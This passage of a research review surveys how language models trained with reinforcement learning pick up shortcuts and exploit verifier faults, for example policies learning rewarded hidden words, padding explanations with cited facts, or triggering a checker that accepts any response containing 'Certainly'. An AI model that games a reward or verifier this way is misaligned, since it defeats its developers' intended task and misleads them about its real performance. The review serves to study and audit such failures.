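| Target feature | Description length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains the number 1 | 0.29 |
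| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 |

For the easiest target, the network stopped relying on the shortcut when only 0.1% of the examples contradicted it, but for the hardest, it kept making mistakes even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 pairs of features in generated English sentences. In one pair, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the lowest shortcut-only rate at which the model solved the task almost perfectly. This rate tended to be lower when the target was easier to extract relative to the shortcut, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. The correlation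 was weakest for GPT-2 (−0.50), which is the closest of their models to those trained with RLVR. Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes this pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to reinforcement learning.

A heuristic baseline supplies roughly half of this predictor by showing how much of the data is evidence against a rule. If a rule scores 70%, the 30% it gets wrong is evidence against it. The other half depends on the model, so it can't be measured from the task alone, and it can easily be decisive. In MNLI, about 90% of the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise are entailments. Despite the other 10%, BERT still treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer".

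### Small models as detectors of shortcuts

A small neural network might make a better baseline than a hand-written rule, because its limits on what it can easily learn may resemble those of a larger network. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a 4-million-parameter version of BERT on MNLI. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 84% for the standard 110-million-parameter version. They read 1,000 training pairs that the small model had confidently got wrong. In 43%, it had answered "contradiction" when the hypothesis contained a negative word such as "not", and in another 43% it had answered "entailment" when the pair shared many words. Earlier researchers had identified both shortcuts by hand.

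The larger model used the same word-overlap shortcut, but less rigidly. On test pairs with high overlap but no entailment, the small model scored 0.44% and the large one 27%, where chance is 50%. Sanh and colleagues also trained the large model combined with the frozen small one, so that it gained little from learning what the small model had already learned. Its score on those pairs rose to 56%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by about three points. This is good evidence that the large model had been using a shortcut the small one also found, because training it away from that shortcut changed its answers where the shortcut fails.

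The method fails if the detector is too capable. With a detector of 41 million parameters, the large model scored 97% on the pairs without entailment but only 3% on similar pairs with entailment, and 28% on MNLI. It had apparently learned to avoid sound methods along with the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) had the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* when they trained their smaller models separately, and got better results by training the smaller and larger models together. A small network's high score may therefore come from a sound method rather than a shortcut, as with the greedy rule for scheduling activities, which is correct.

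Utama and colleagues limited the detector's training data instead of its architecture. Their detector was a copy of the main model trained for several epochs on a small sample (2,000 examples for MNLI). Giving less weight to the training examples that this copy confidently got right raised the main model's accuracy on the whole word-overlap test set from 61.5% to 68.6%. A detector designed specifically for word overlap raised it to 69.2%, so the copy found the shortcut almost as well without being designed for it. Such a copy is therefore a promising baseline, and it needs far less training than the full run.

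Even a correctly identified shortcut may explain little of what a network does. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on logic puzzles in which the number of rules helps predict the answer. They drew the facts and rules at random and then worked out the answer. BERT scored 95.5% on new puzzles of this kind that needed six steps of reasoning, but only 57.3% on six-step puzzles made by choosing the answers first and then drawing facts and rules to fit. Even after training on both kinds, its accuracy on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2% when the second method was changed slightly.

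BERT could have solved every puzzle correctly, as Zhang and colleagues showed by constructing weights by hand that do so. It learned statistical patterns instead, but counting rules could hardly explain its score of 95.5%. A rule-counting baseline would have correctly indicated a shortcut but missed most of what BERT had learned.

### What a failed baseline means

A baseline can also find nothing where an easy shortcut exists. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that the two together gave away the label:

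| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word predicts the label by itself. A baseline given only the premise or only the hypothesis cannot detect the code, but a network given both can score 100% without understanding the sentences.

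Feng and colleagues then looked for natural shortcuts of this sort in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the hypothesis. Researchers often call the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong "hard", assuming that they require real inference. But adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the hard examples. In one of them, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". No person would see a contradiction between the two, but children in front of cameras tend to be smiling in the training data.

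A baseline that beats chance on fresh examples therefore shows that a shortcut exists, while one that fails rules out only the patterns it could have expressed. Filtering a dataset against many baselines does not remove this limitation. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, were selected to defeat a collection of partial-input and heuristic classifiers. BERT, which read the full input, still solved the test easily.

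## Reinforcement-learning experiments with a planted shortcut

A supervised network learns from the label of every example, but a policy in RLVR learns only from the responses it samples, so a strategy's propensity (how often the policy samples it) matters as well as its accuracy. Most of the experiments below plant a shortcut, such as a cue in the prompt, a rewarded keyword or a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A short calculation shows why the policy may not adopt the most accurate strategy.

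### The initial push on a strategy

In a simple model, every response follows one of several strategies, and the policy has a score θ for each. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of its score. A strategy's probability, or propensity, is *p*, and its success rate is *a*. The policy's average success rate, *q*, is the sum of *p* × *a* over all strategies.

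A small increase in one strategy's score adds probability to that strategy at a rate *p* and removes the same amount from all strategies in proportion to their current shares. The added probability earns *a*, and the removed probability was earning the average, *q*. The effect on the average success rate is therefore

∂*q*/∂θ = *pa* − *pq* = *p*(*a* − *q*)

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same expression for a model that first picks a reasoning pattern and then produces an answer. GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For rewards of 0 or 1, that standard deviation is close to √(*q*(1 − *q*)) in a large group. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, show that the expected GRPO update is then roughly the ordinary gradient divided by this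 quantity, which gives

initial push = *p*(*a* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

A rule's success rate matters only in comparison with *q*. Training will discourage a rule that scores 35% if the policy already averages 40%, even though the rule looks like a shortcut next to blind guessing at 20%. The propensity multiplies the difference between the success rate and *q*.

Take a policy that averages 40% and two rules that it sometimes follows:

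| | Success rate | Propensity | Margin over *q* | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Rule B | 55% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.0612 |

Training pushes the model toward rule B 100 times as strongly as toward rule A, although a designer who ranked the two by accuracy would pick A. With the 2,048 rollouts per update that Alam and Rastogi used, A would appear in about two rollouts and B in about 410.

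The formula describes only the start of training and treats all prompts as alike. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so *a* and *q* vary from prompt to prompt. The formula also does not account for the tendency of two strategies with mostly the same wording to rise or fall together.

### When the more accurate rule can take over

As B spreads, *q* rises towards 55% and B's margin shrinks to zero, while A's margin is still about 15 points. If the policy still follows A occasionally and few other responses remain, *q* eventually passes 55%. B's push then turns negative and only A's stays positive, so in this simple model A always takes over in the end.

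It may take a very long time, though. Once only A and B remain, the time A needs to reach half of all responses is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share. From 0.1%, it needs over nine times as long as from 1%. A's share may even have shrunk before that stage, because a strategy with a positive push can still lose share while B's score rises faster. A real run also samples a finite number of responses, so it may stop producing A.

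Chen and colleagues prove two results, assuming that each pattern's success rate stays fixed. If the policy's average success rate is already higher than that of every pattern except the best, the best pattern takes over quickly. If the second-best pattern is also above the average, as B is here, the best may take over only after a delay. Their upper limit on this delay grows faster than exponentially with the combined propensity of every pattern except the second-best, divided by the propensity of the best. Their example of a slow case has a ratio of 6, whereas the ratio for A is 800. A run may take less time than the upper limit, but the result gives a designer little reason to count on A appearing within a few hundred updates.

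Many training runs also penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the best achievable policy uses each strategy in proportion to *p* × exp(*a*/β), where *p* is the starting propensity. That policy would use A more than B for any β below about 0.028, and Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a value used in practice. A ranking by accuracy therefore correctly predicts which strategy the policy would favour if training ran for long enough, but it is little help in predicting which one the policy will favour when the developer stops training.

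The wait is shorter if the policy already follows A more often before reinforcement learning starts. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of A would have this effect, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for rare but effective reasoning patterns. It works just as well for shortcuts, so if the fine-tuning data happen to contain one, the policy starts out likely to use it.

Their experiments broadly support the theory. They trained a 500-million-parameter Qwen model on a simple version of Countdown and on long sums, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Before and after training, they sorted the model's responses into patterns and estimated how often each pattern led to a correct answer. Training moved the model towards the most successful patterns, while on Countdown each pattern's success rate hardly changed. When they varied the fine-tuning data, one starting model found the best pattern quickly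 and another took much longer. The sorting is a weak point, because on most tasks another language model both defined the patterns and assigned responses to them.

### Responses the starting model already favours

Measurements on ordinary mathematics problems also suggest that propensity matters a great deal. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained three small models with GRPO on about 40,000 problems. During training, the policy's responses became increasingly likely under the starting model. Performance improved mostly on problems where the starting model already gave correct solutions a high likelihood. Training tended to make correct solutions even rarer on problems where they had been unlikely.

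A model's success rate with one attempt per problem can rise even as it solves fewer of the problems over many attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 11.6% to 29.4% with one attempt per problem, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern with much the same factor *p* as above. A correct response that the policy rarely samples gets few updates. Penalising a wrong response can also make another wrong response more likely, because most of the probability it loses goes to whichever response is already most likely, correct or not.

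They also tracked how often Qwen2.5-Math solved problems by writing code instead of reasoning in words. Words were more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During training, the policy almost entirely stopped using code, even on Minerva. In this case, the two methods' accuracy on the training problems would have correctly predicted which one the policy came to use, but their accuracy on Minerva would not have.

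High likelihood and high accuracy usually go together in such data, so it is hard to tell which of them determines what reinforcement learning amplifies. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, had more control because they pretrained their own models on known mixtures of datasets. Each dataset had a recognisable style, so they could see which one a response imitated. Before reinforcement learning, one model with 150 million parameters wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, both of which use code. During reinforcement learning on school arithmetic, the model switched almost entirely to the rarer TinyGSM style within one pass through the problems.

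Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new model started with a similar mix of styles, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. This time the model converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 style during reinforcement learning, and its accuracy fell.

The push formula is consistent with both outcomes. If the remaining 10% of responses earned nothing, the more common style gets the larger push whenever its accuracy is at least about 92% of the other's. A modest difference between the two starting models could therefore have determined which style won. Predicting the winner from accuracy alone would have been right the first time and wrong the second, and predicting it from frequency alone would have been wrong and then right.

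Zhao and colleagues found that the most accurate output format came to dominate in most of their runs, but the result also depended on model size. Models with a billion parameters ended up writing solutions in words, even where a smaller model pretrained on the same data had converged on TinyGSM's code. For one of these larger models, words had been the least common format at the start. This is a problem for using a small network as a detector, because a small copy of the policy may behave differently from the policy itself.

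### Extractable features

Cruz and colleagues repeated Lovering and colleagues' extractability experiment with reinforcement learning two years later. Theirs appears to be the first study to measure the features in advance and then check which one a policy trained by reinforcement learning learned to use.

In these experiments, GPT-2 received the opening of a film review and wrote the next 48 tokens. The reward was higher for positive text if the prompt contained a planted target feature, and for negative text if it did not. During training, every prompt with the target also contained a second feature, the shortcut. In some runs, the shortcut also appeared without the target. Prompts with the target alone appeared only in the tests. A policy that relied on the shortcut would write the wrong kind of review whenever a prompt contained only one of the two features.

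The table gives the relative extractability of each pair, which is low when the shortcut is the easier feature to extract.

| Target feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|
| An even number of spaces near the start | A leading hyphen | 0.19 |
| A high rating out of ten | The word "review" | 0.57 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The article "a" | 0.65 |
| A dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | A hash sign | 1.33 |
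| A dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | A hash sign | 1.58 |
| A leading hyphen | An even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 |

When nothing in training separated the two features, reward on the conflicting test prompts rose with relative extractability. The policy learned the leading hyphen whether it was the target or only the shortcut. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger GPT-2 and with a task about toxic text.

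Contrary evidence had much the same effect as in supervised learning. For the film-or-movie pair, the policy stopped relying on the shortcut when 1% of the training prompts contained the shortcut alone. The figure was 5% for the rating and 50% for the count of spaces. At high levels of contrary evidence, the policy trained on the count of spaces also began to fail on prompts that contained both features. It had probably learned to ignore the target and write negative reviews for every prompt, which earned reward on most of the training prompts.

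This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure features before training, although each setting had only a handful of tasks, and the researchers discarded runs in which the policy failed on prompts with neither feature. But unlike in RLVR, the rewards came from a sentiment classifier, which gives every text a graded score, and there was no right answer to work out. More importantly, Cruz and colleagues deliberately started from a version of GPT-2 with no bias towards positive or negative text. The policy therefore produced both kinds of text from the first step and only had to learn which kind to produce for each cue. The experiment is good evidence about availability, but it can't show whether a policy would discover a behaviour that it rarely produces.

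### A cue that works for one tool and not for another

A more recent GRPO experiment, *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does test what happens when training fails to reinforce the relevant behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics questions, for which running Python code helps. In some runs, every factual question carried a cue suggesting search, such as a tag imitating an entry in a web index. In other runs, every mathematics question carried a cue suggesting code, such as the header of a Python notebook. In either case, the presence or absence of the cue was enough to predict the intended tool for every question.

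The policy learned only the search cues. On easy mathematics problems, where a search is useless, it searched 40.1% of the time with the web-index tag and 0.9% of the time without it. The code cues hardly changed how often it ran Python on factual questions.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the policy learned about each tool. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed at 45–50%. Running Python probably brought little extra reward, so training would not have made it more common, with or without the cue.

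The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers attached the code cues to the factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points. A Python header on every factual question gives a classifier exactly as much information as a web-index tag, but the language model apparently already associated the tag with searching.

They also weakened the correlation between factual questions and one cue, an instruction about formatting the answer. With a perfect correlation, the cue raised searches on mathematics problems by 21.7 points. When 80% or 90% of the questions with the cue were factual, the increase was about 12 points, and at 70% there was no increase. A baseline would still have flagged the cue at 70%. Each condition had only one run of 30 updates, so the exact threshold may be unreliable, and longer training might have lowered it.

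### Rewarded keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) directly measures how long a policy takes to find something it rarely does. Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools and computing power for training models, asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest. The reward favoured stories that contained a certain word, but the prompt did not mention this. In this report's terms, this is a verifier error because the reward goes to something unrelated to the task.

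| Word | Share of stories before training | Updates until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The order is exactly what propensity would predict. An accuracy ranking could not have produced it, because every word earned the same reward.

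The delay grows much more slowly than the words get rarer. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about four times as long. If the reward depends only on the word, *a* is 1 and *q* equals *p* in the push formula, so the push is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The time to reach 50% is then roughly proportional to 1/√*p*, so a word 25 times rarer should take about five times as long, which is close to the observed figure. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it would take roughly 25 times as long or more. A reward that almost no response earns varies very little, so dividing by its standard deviation makes the push towards rare behaviours larger.

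"Tuesday" was slower than this. It was half as common as "copper", so it should have needed about 64 updates, but it had reached only 47.7% after 100. One reason may be that it is harder to fit into such a story. A story can include "copper" just by mentioning a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. With "Tuesday", the model began to write different stories, and the share that mentioned iron, for example, rose by 20 points. Chance may also have played a part. All six starting frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the researchers looked at 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them and "copper" in two.

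Prime Intellect concludes that rarity only delays a behaviour and doesn't make it safe to ignore. This seems right for behaviours that the run samples. But 100 updates of 128 stories produce only 12,800 stories, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses would almost certainly not appear. A single word such as "Tuesday" is also about the simplest behaviour that a policy can produce by chance, and a rule that takes several steps to apply may well be much rarer.

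### Competition from the intended task

A second set of experiments kept the hidden reward fixed and changed the visible task. The model had to write about the benefits of exercise under constraints such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The score combined a visible reward for meeting the constraints with a hidden reward for including the word "silver".

| Visible reward | How it developed | Updates until half the responses contain "silver" |
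|---|---|---|
| Only for meeting every constraint | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| For the easiest constraint alone | at its maximum from the start | 47 |
| For meeting any one constraint | at its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all constraints | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven constraints | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Exploitation began twice as early in the first version as in the last. If every response in a group gets the same visible reward, because the task is either impossible or trivial, that reward doesn't affect the update, and only the hidden reward distinguishes the responses. If the visible reward varies, it competes with the hidden one. Gaps of a few updates, such as the one between 47 and 51, could easily be noise, but the overall pattern fits this explanation.

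Making the intended task too hard could therefore lead a model to exploit a shortcut sooner, even if the designer doesn't change the shortcut. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", the model exploited the hidden reward for "silver" more readily, even though the word contains a "v". The ban limited the visible score because so many ordinary words contain a "v", and once that score stopped improving, the model could gain more reward only by using "silver".

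The wording of the prompt also changed the timing. In the one-billion-parameter model, use of the shortcut took off after 64 updates with no extra instruction, and after 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "not", which would mean its propensity was higher. A three-billion-parameter model showed a smaller difference in the same direction, taking 53 updates with the instruction and 66 without it.

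Both sets of experiments suggest that a forecast of onset needs to include the training settings. *SimHack* (2026) makes this point more generally. A policy that exploits the reward more often before training can take longer to reach the stage where it exploits it most of the time, and the same starting policy can have very different onsets when the curriculum, the learning rate or the number of rollouts changes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) keeps the training settings fixed and tests a forecast based on exposure that also accounts for the verifier's behaviour.

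### Strategies that change on harder problems

In the experiments so far, the policy either followed a shortcut or did not, but Pang and Wang found one that used a brute-force method only on problems outside its training range. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that gave a function's code and an output and asked for two different inputs that would produce that output. The policy could reason back through the code, which they call derivation, or try out whole candidate inputs as a brute-force baseline would, which they call enumeration. The verifier only ran the function on the proposed inputs, so it rewarded correct answers from either method.

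On new functions with problems of the usual size, the trained policy used derivation in 85% of its responses and scored about 90%. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. On the most extreme set, where inputs and outputs differed in length, its score fell to 6%. Most failures were enumerations that hit the length limit.

This policy behaved little like a brute-force baseline on problems of the usual size. That comparison would have been a poor predictor of what the policy did next, because it had kept its earlier tendency to enumerate, which the training problems had rarely triggered.

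Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal number of problems that had only one possible input. This almost doubled the use of derivation on the harder problems and improved accuracy there, while accuracy on the usual problems hardly changed. Training with a length limit of 5,000 tokens instead of 8,000 also led to more derivation. They attribute this to derivation raising the chance of success more per token, since each step rules out many candidates, while enumeration rules them out one at a time. In the push formula, a tighter limit lowers enumeration's success rate and widens derivation's lead.

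The policy used derivation most often when trained on three single-input problems for every ordinary one, but it was less accurate than when trained on equal numbers of each. It made more mistakes in the derivations and had less practice in finding several different inputs. A baseline that follows its rule perfectly measures only what the rule can achieve. A policy that makes mistakes in following the same rule may earn much less reward, and so be reinforced less for using it.

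### Wrong answers that many prompts share

The number of prompts that share a verifier error may affect whether that error grows during training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny transformer that multiplied single digits. With only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the exact probability of every answer at every step. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. In some runs each prompt had its own wrong answer, and in others many or all prompts shared one. The false-positive rate was the same in all runs.

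Suppose a fraction *u* of the prompts accept a certain wrong answer and the policy is equally likely to give it on every prompt. Giving that answer everywhere then has a success rate of *u*, so by the push formula, the push is proportional to *p*(*u* − *q*). Prompts that accept the answer make it more common, but prompts that reject it make it less common everywhere, because all prompts share the same network. The answer should therefore spread if nearly all prompts accept it and fade if few do. As the policy improves, *q* rises, so an answer may spread early in training and fade later.

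Before training, 12.8% of the responses that earned a reward were wrong. With GRPO, this share fell by about 10 percentage points when every prompt had its own wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all prompts shared one. The effect switched from a fall to a rise when about 27% of the prompts shared a wrong answer. That is lower than a simple comparison of *u* with *q* suggests, because the starting model already tended to give each wrong answer mainly on the prompts where it earned a reward.

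When the researchers gave every prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts sharing the answer made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the effect comes from shared parameters. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the optimiser and the learning rate. With another training method and a low learning rate, the shared error made up an average of 16% of rewarded responses at the end of training, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

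A comparison of two repairs is the most useful result for someone auditing a verifier. The starting model now had both kinds of error. The verifier accepted one wrong answer on every prompt and another that was specific to each prompt. One repair removed the shared answer and the other removed all the prompt-specific ones, so both eliminated the same number of errors. After training at the lower learning rate, the policy was 98.7% accurate with the first repair and 90.9% accurate with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

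A designer who runs constant answers through the verifier will find this sort of shared error, so the crudest baseline may be more useful here than a sophisticated one. The designer would still need to check whether the policy ever gives those answers. Li and colleagues planted their errors through supervised training, so the model produced them from the start, and they have not yet tested the effect in a full-sized language model. In such a model, a shared mistake is more likely to be a common type of error than the same two digits every time.

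## Audits of the verifier alone

A designer can audit a verifier without running any model by writing responses of known quality, feeding them to the verifier and counting the errors. But a fault can affect training only if the policy triggers it, so it is unclear how much such an audit can predict.

### An exact score for explanations

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this idea in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They again used access-control programs that allow or block a request described by ten facts. This time the model sees the program's rules and decision, and must explain the decision in two to four sentences. Fixed text patterns then pick out the facts the explanation cites.

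Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so the researchers could compute the true reasons for every decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of facts that forces the decision, whatever the other facts are, and includes no unnecessary ones. A decision may have several. The true score of an explanation combines two quantities:

- *precision*, the share of the cited facts that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason;
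- *recall*, the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites.

true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An explanation loses points if it is too long or states the wrong decision. One explanation from the experiments cited eight facts when only three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall 1, so its score was 0.55.

The researchers then built seven degraded verifiers, each with a fault that practitioners might plausibly introduce:

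- *Outcome-only* checks that the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- *Sufficiency* measures how far the cited facts fix the decision, so irrelevant facts cost nothing.
- *Recall-only* leaves precision out of the score.
- *Extraction noise* flips each fact between cited and uncited with a fixed probability.
- *Coarse taxonomy* treats certain related facts as the same fact.
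- *Stale policy* computes the reasons from a program with one rule missing.
- *LLM judge* has a language model decide which facts the explanation cites.

### Selection error and the signed gap

For each of 60 requests, the researchers generated six kinds of explanation from templates. One kind cited a minimal sufficient reason, another half of one, another all ten facts, and another none. The remaining two stated the wrong decision or cited only irrelevant facts. They scored these texts with every verifier and computed two quantities:

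- *selection error*, the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half;
- *signed gap*, the verifier's average score minus the average true score. A verifier with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

Suppose a decision has a single minimal sufficient reason of four facts. An explanation that cites two of them has a true score of 0.67, and one that cites all ten facts has a true score of 0.57. The sufficiency verifier gives full marks for citing all ten and less for citing two, so it ranks the worse explanation higher.

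Selection error matters because GRPO and similar methods compare rollouts with one another. If a group of *G* rollouts has rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i*, before any rescaling, is

*r*ᵢ − average = (1/*G*) × the sum over all *j* of (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

An advantage is an average of pairwise comparisons between rollouts, so the error cancels if a verifier scores every rollout 0.3 too low. If it ranks two rollouts in the wrong order, their comparison enters the update with the wrong sign.

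For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, let *J* be the rate at which it accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If its errors are random, the selection error between a right and a wrong answer is (1 − *J*)/2. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training improves the policy when *J* is positive, leaves it drifting when *J* is zero and makes it worse when *J* is negative. Training should therefore work as long as selection error is below one half. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that experiments on code agreed with this prediction, although accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones at the same *J*.

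### Four outcomes

Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against each verifier for 150 steps, with eight rollouts per step, while also computing the true score. Before these runs, the model had learned from example explanations, and it started with a true score of 0.731 on 96 requests to programs it had not trained on. Where the table gives two values, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps without signal | True score after training |
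|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
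| Stale policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

With the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to pad its explanations with more cited facts. In the first run, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier scored the same explanations at 0.940. The number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring length alone would have missed the change. Training with the recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour.

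Citing all ten facts every time is a constant-answer baseline. It earns full marks from the sufficiency verifier, and the policy moved towards it.

A baseline that earns full marks from a verifier is not enough to predict that the policy will exploit it. A constant baseline that states the decision and gives no reasons earns full marks from the outcome-only verifier, but the policy kept giving reasons. Almost every rollout already stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all eight rollouts earned the same reward and the model learned nothing from them. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score. The policy scored lower than it did with exact training almost entirely because it did not improve.

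Noise gave the policy no such blind spot to exploit, but it diluted the signal. With a 15% chance of misreading each of ten facts, the verifier misreads at least one in about 80% of explanations, and the true score ended below its starting value. Noise did about as much harm as padding, but the policy behaved differently, and the verifier's scores were too low with noise and too high with padding.

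The remaining verifiers did little or no harm because they mostly preserved the ranking. By the end of training, the stale-policy verifier's scores were more than 0.3 too low, yet both of its runs matched the exact runs. The coarse taxonomy's second run was a partial exception, since it ended 0.065 below the average exact run and the researchers had set 0.05 as the limit for calling a verifier harmless.

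The LLM judge gave the starting policy's explanations an average of 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. On the template texts, the judge's scores were slightly too low and it rarely misranked a pair, and training against it was harmless. This supports the use of selection error, but it also shows that the sign of the gap between the judge's score and the true score can depend on which texts the auditor chooses.

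### Forecasting the damage

To forecast how much harm a verifier would do, Arunkumar and colleagues needed one more quantity, *u*, the share of steps in which the eight rollouts did not all earn the same reward. They defined damage as the true score after exact training minus the true score after training with the degraded verifier, and fitted

damage ≈ β × selection error × *u*

with β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The formula explains 92% of the variation across 13 runs. However, *u* depends on the policy. A designer could estimate it from a short pilot run, so the full forecast is not based on the verifier alone. The researchers also made this fit after training, including the version of the audit that supplied the selection errors.

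The pilot quantity also explains why optimistic verifiers appear to be 2.3 times as damaging. The sufficiency verifier and 15% noise had similar selection errors and did similar damage, about 0.2 in each run. The sufficiency runs had little more than half as many useful updates, so their β is higher. Refitting the same data without *u* gives a β of about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, reversing the order, mainly because of the outcome-only run.

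The replication was a fairer test because the researchers recorded their predictions first. They rewrote the training code and ran it in eight more configurations, with two models, different numbers of trainable parameters and different numerical precisions. The same types of outcome recurred. Training against the sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten comparisons, exceeding two standard errors in seven. The stale-policy and coarse verifiers remained harmless. Optimistic verifiers also looked worse without any correction for *u*. With the same model and settings, the damage at two seeds was 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency verifier, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 for 15% noise.

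The size of the damage did not replicate. Sufficiency had cost an average of 0.218 in the original experiments, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. In the first new configuration, the formula predicted:

| Verifier | Predicted damage | Observed damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Outcome-only | 0.389 | 0.033 |
| Stale policy | 0.051 | −0.004 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.065 | 0.040 |

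The formula correctly predicted that sufficiency would do more damage than the stale policy or the coarse taxonomy, but it wrongly predicted that outcome-only would do the most. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller effects, including the number of trainable parameters and the precision of the weights, but none accounted for them.

With more training on examples beforehand, Phi-3.5-mini's damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. This is weak evidence that a policy must reach a certain level of competence before it can exploit a verifier, because the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

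### Similar faults with different outcomes

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a verifier's overall error rate did not predict the outcome of training. They trained two models on sums of decimals from Reasoning Gym with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and planted faults in an otherwise perfect verifier. The table gives accuracy on new sums after training.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
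|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
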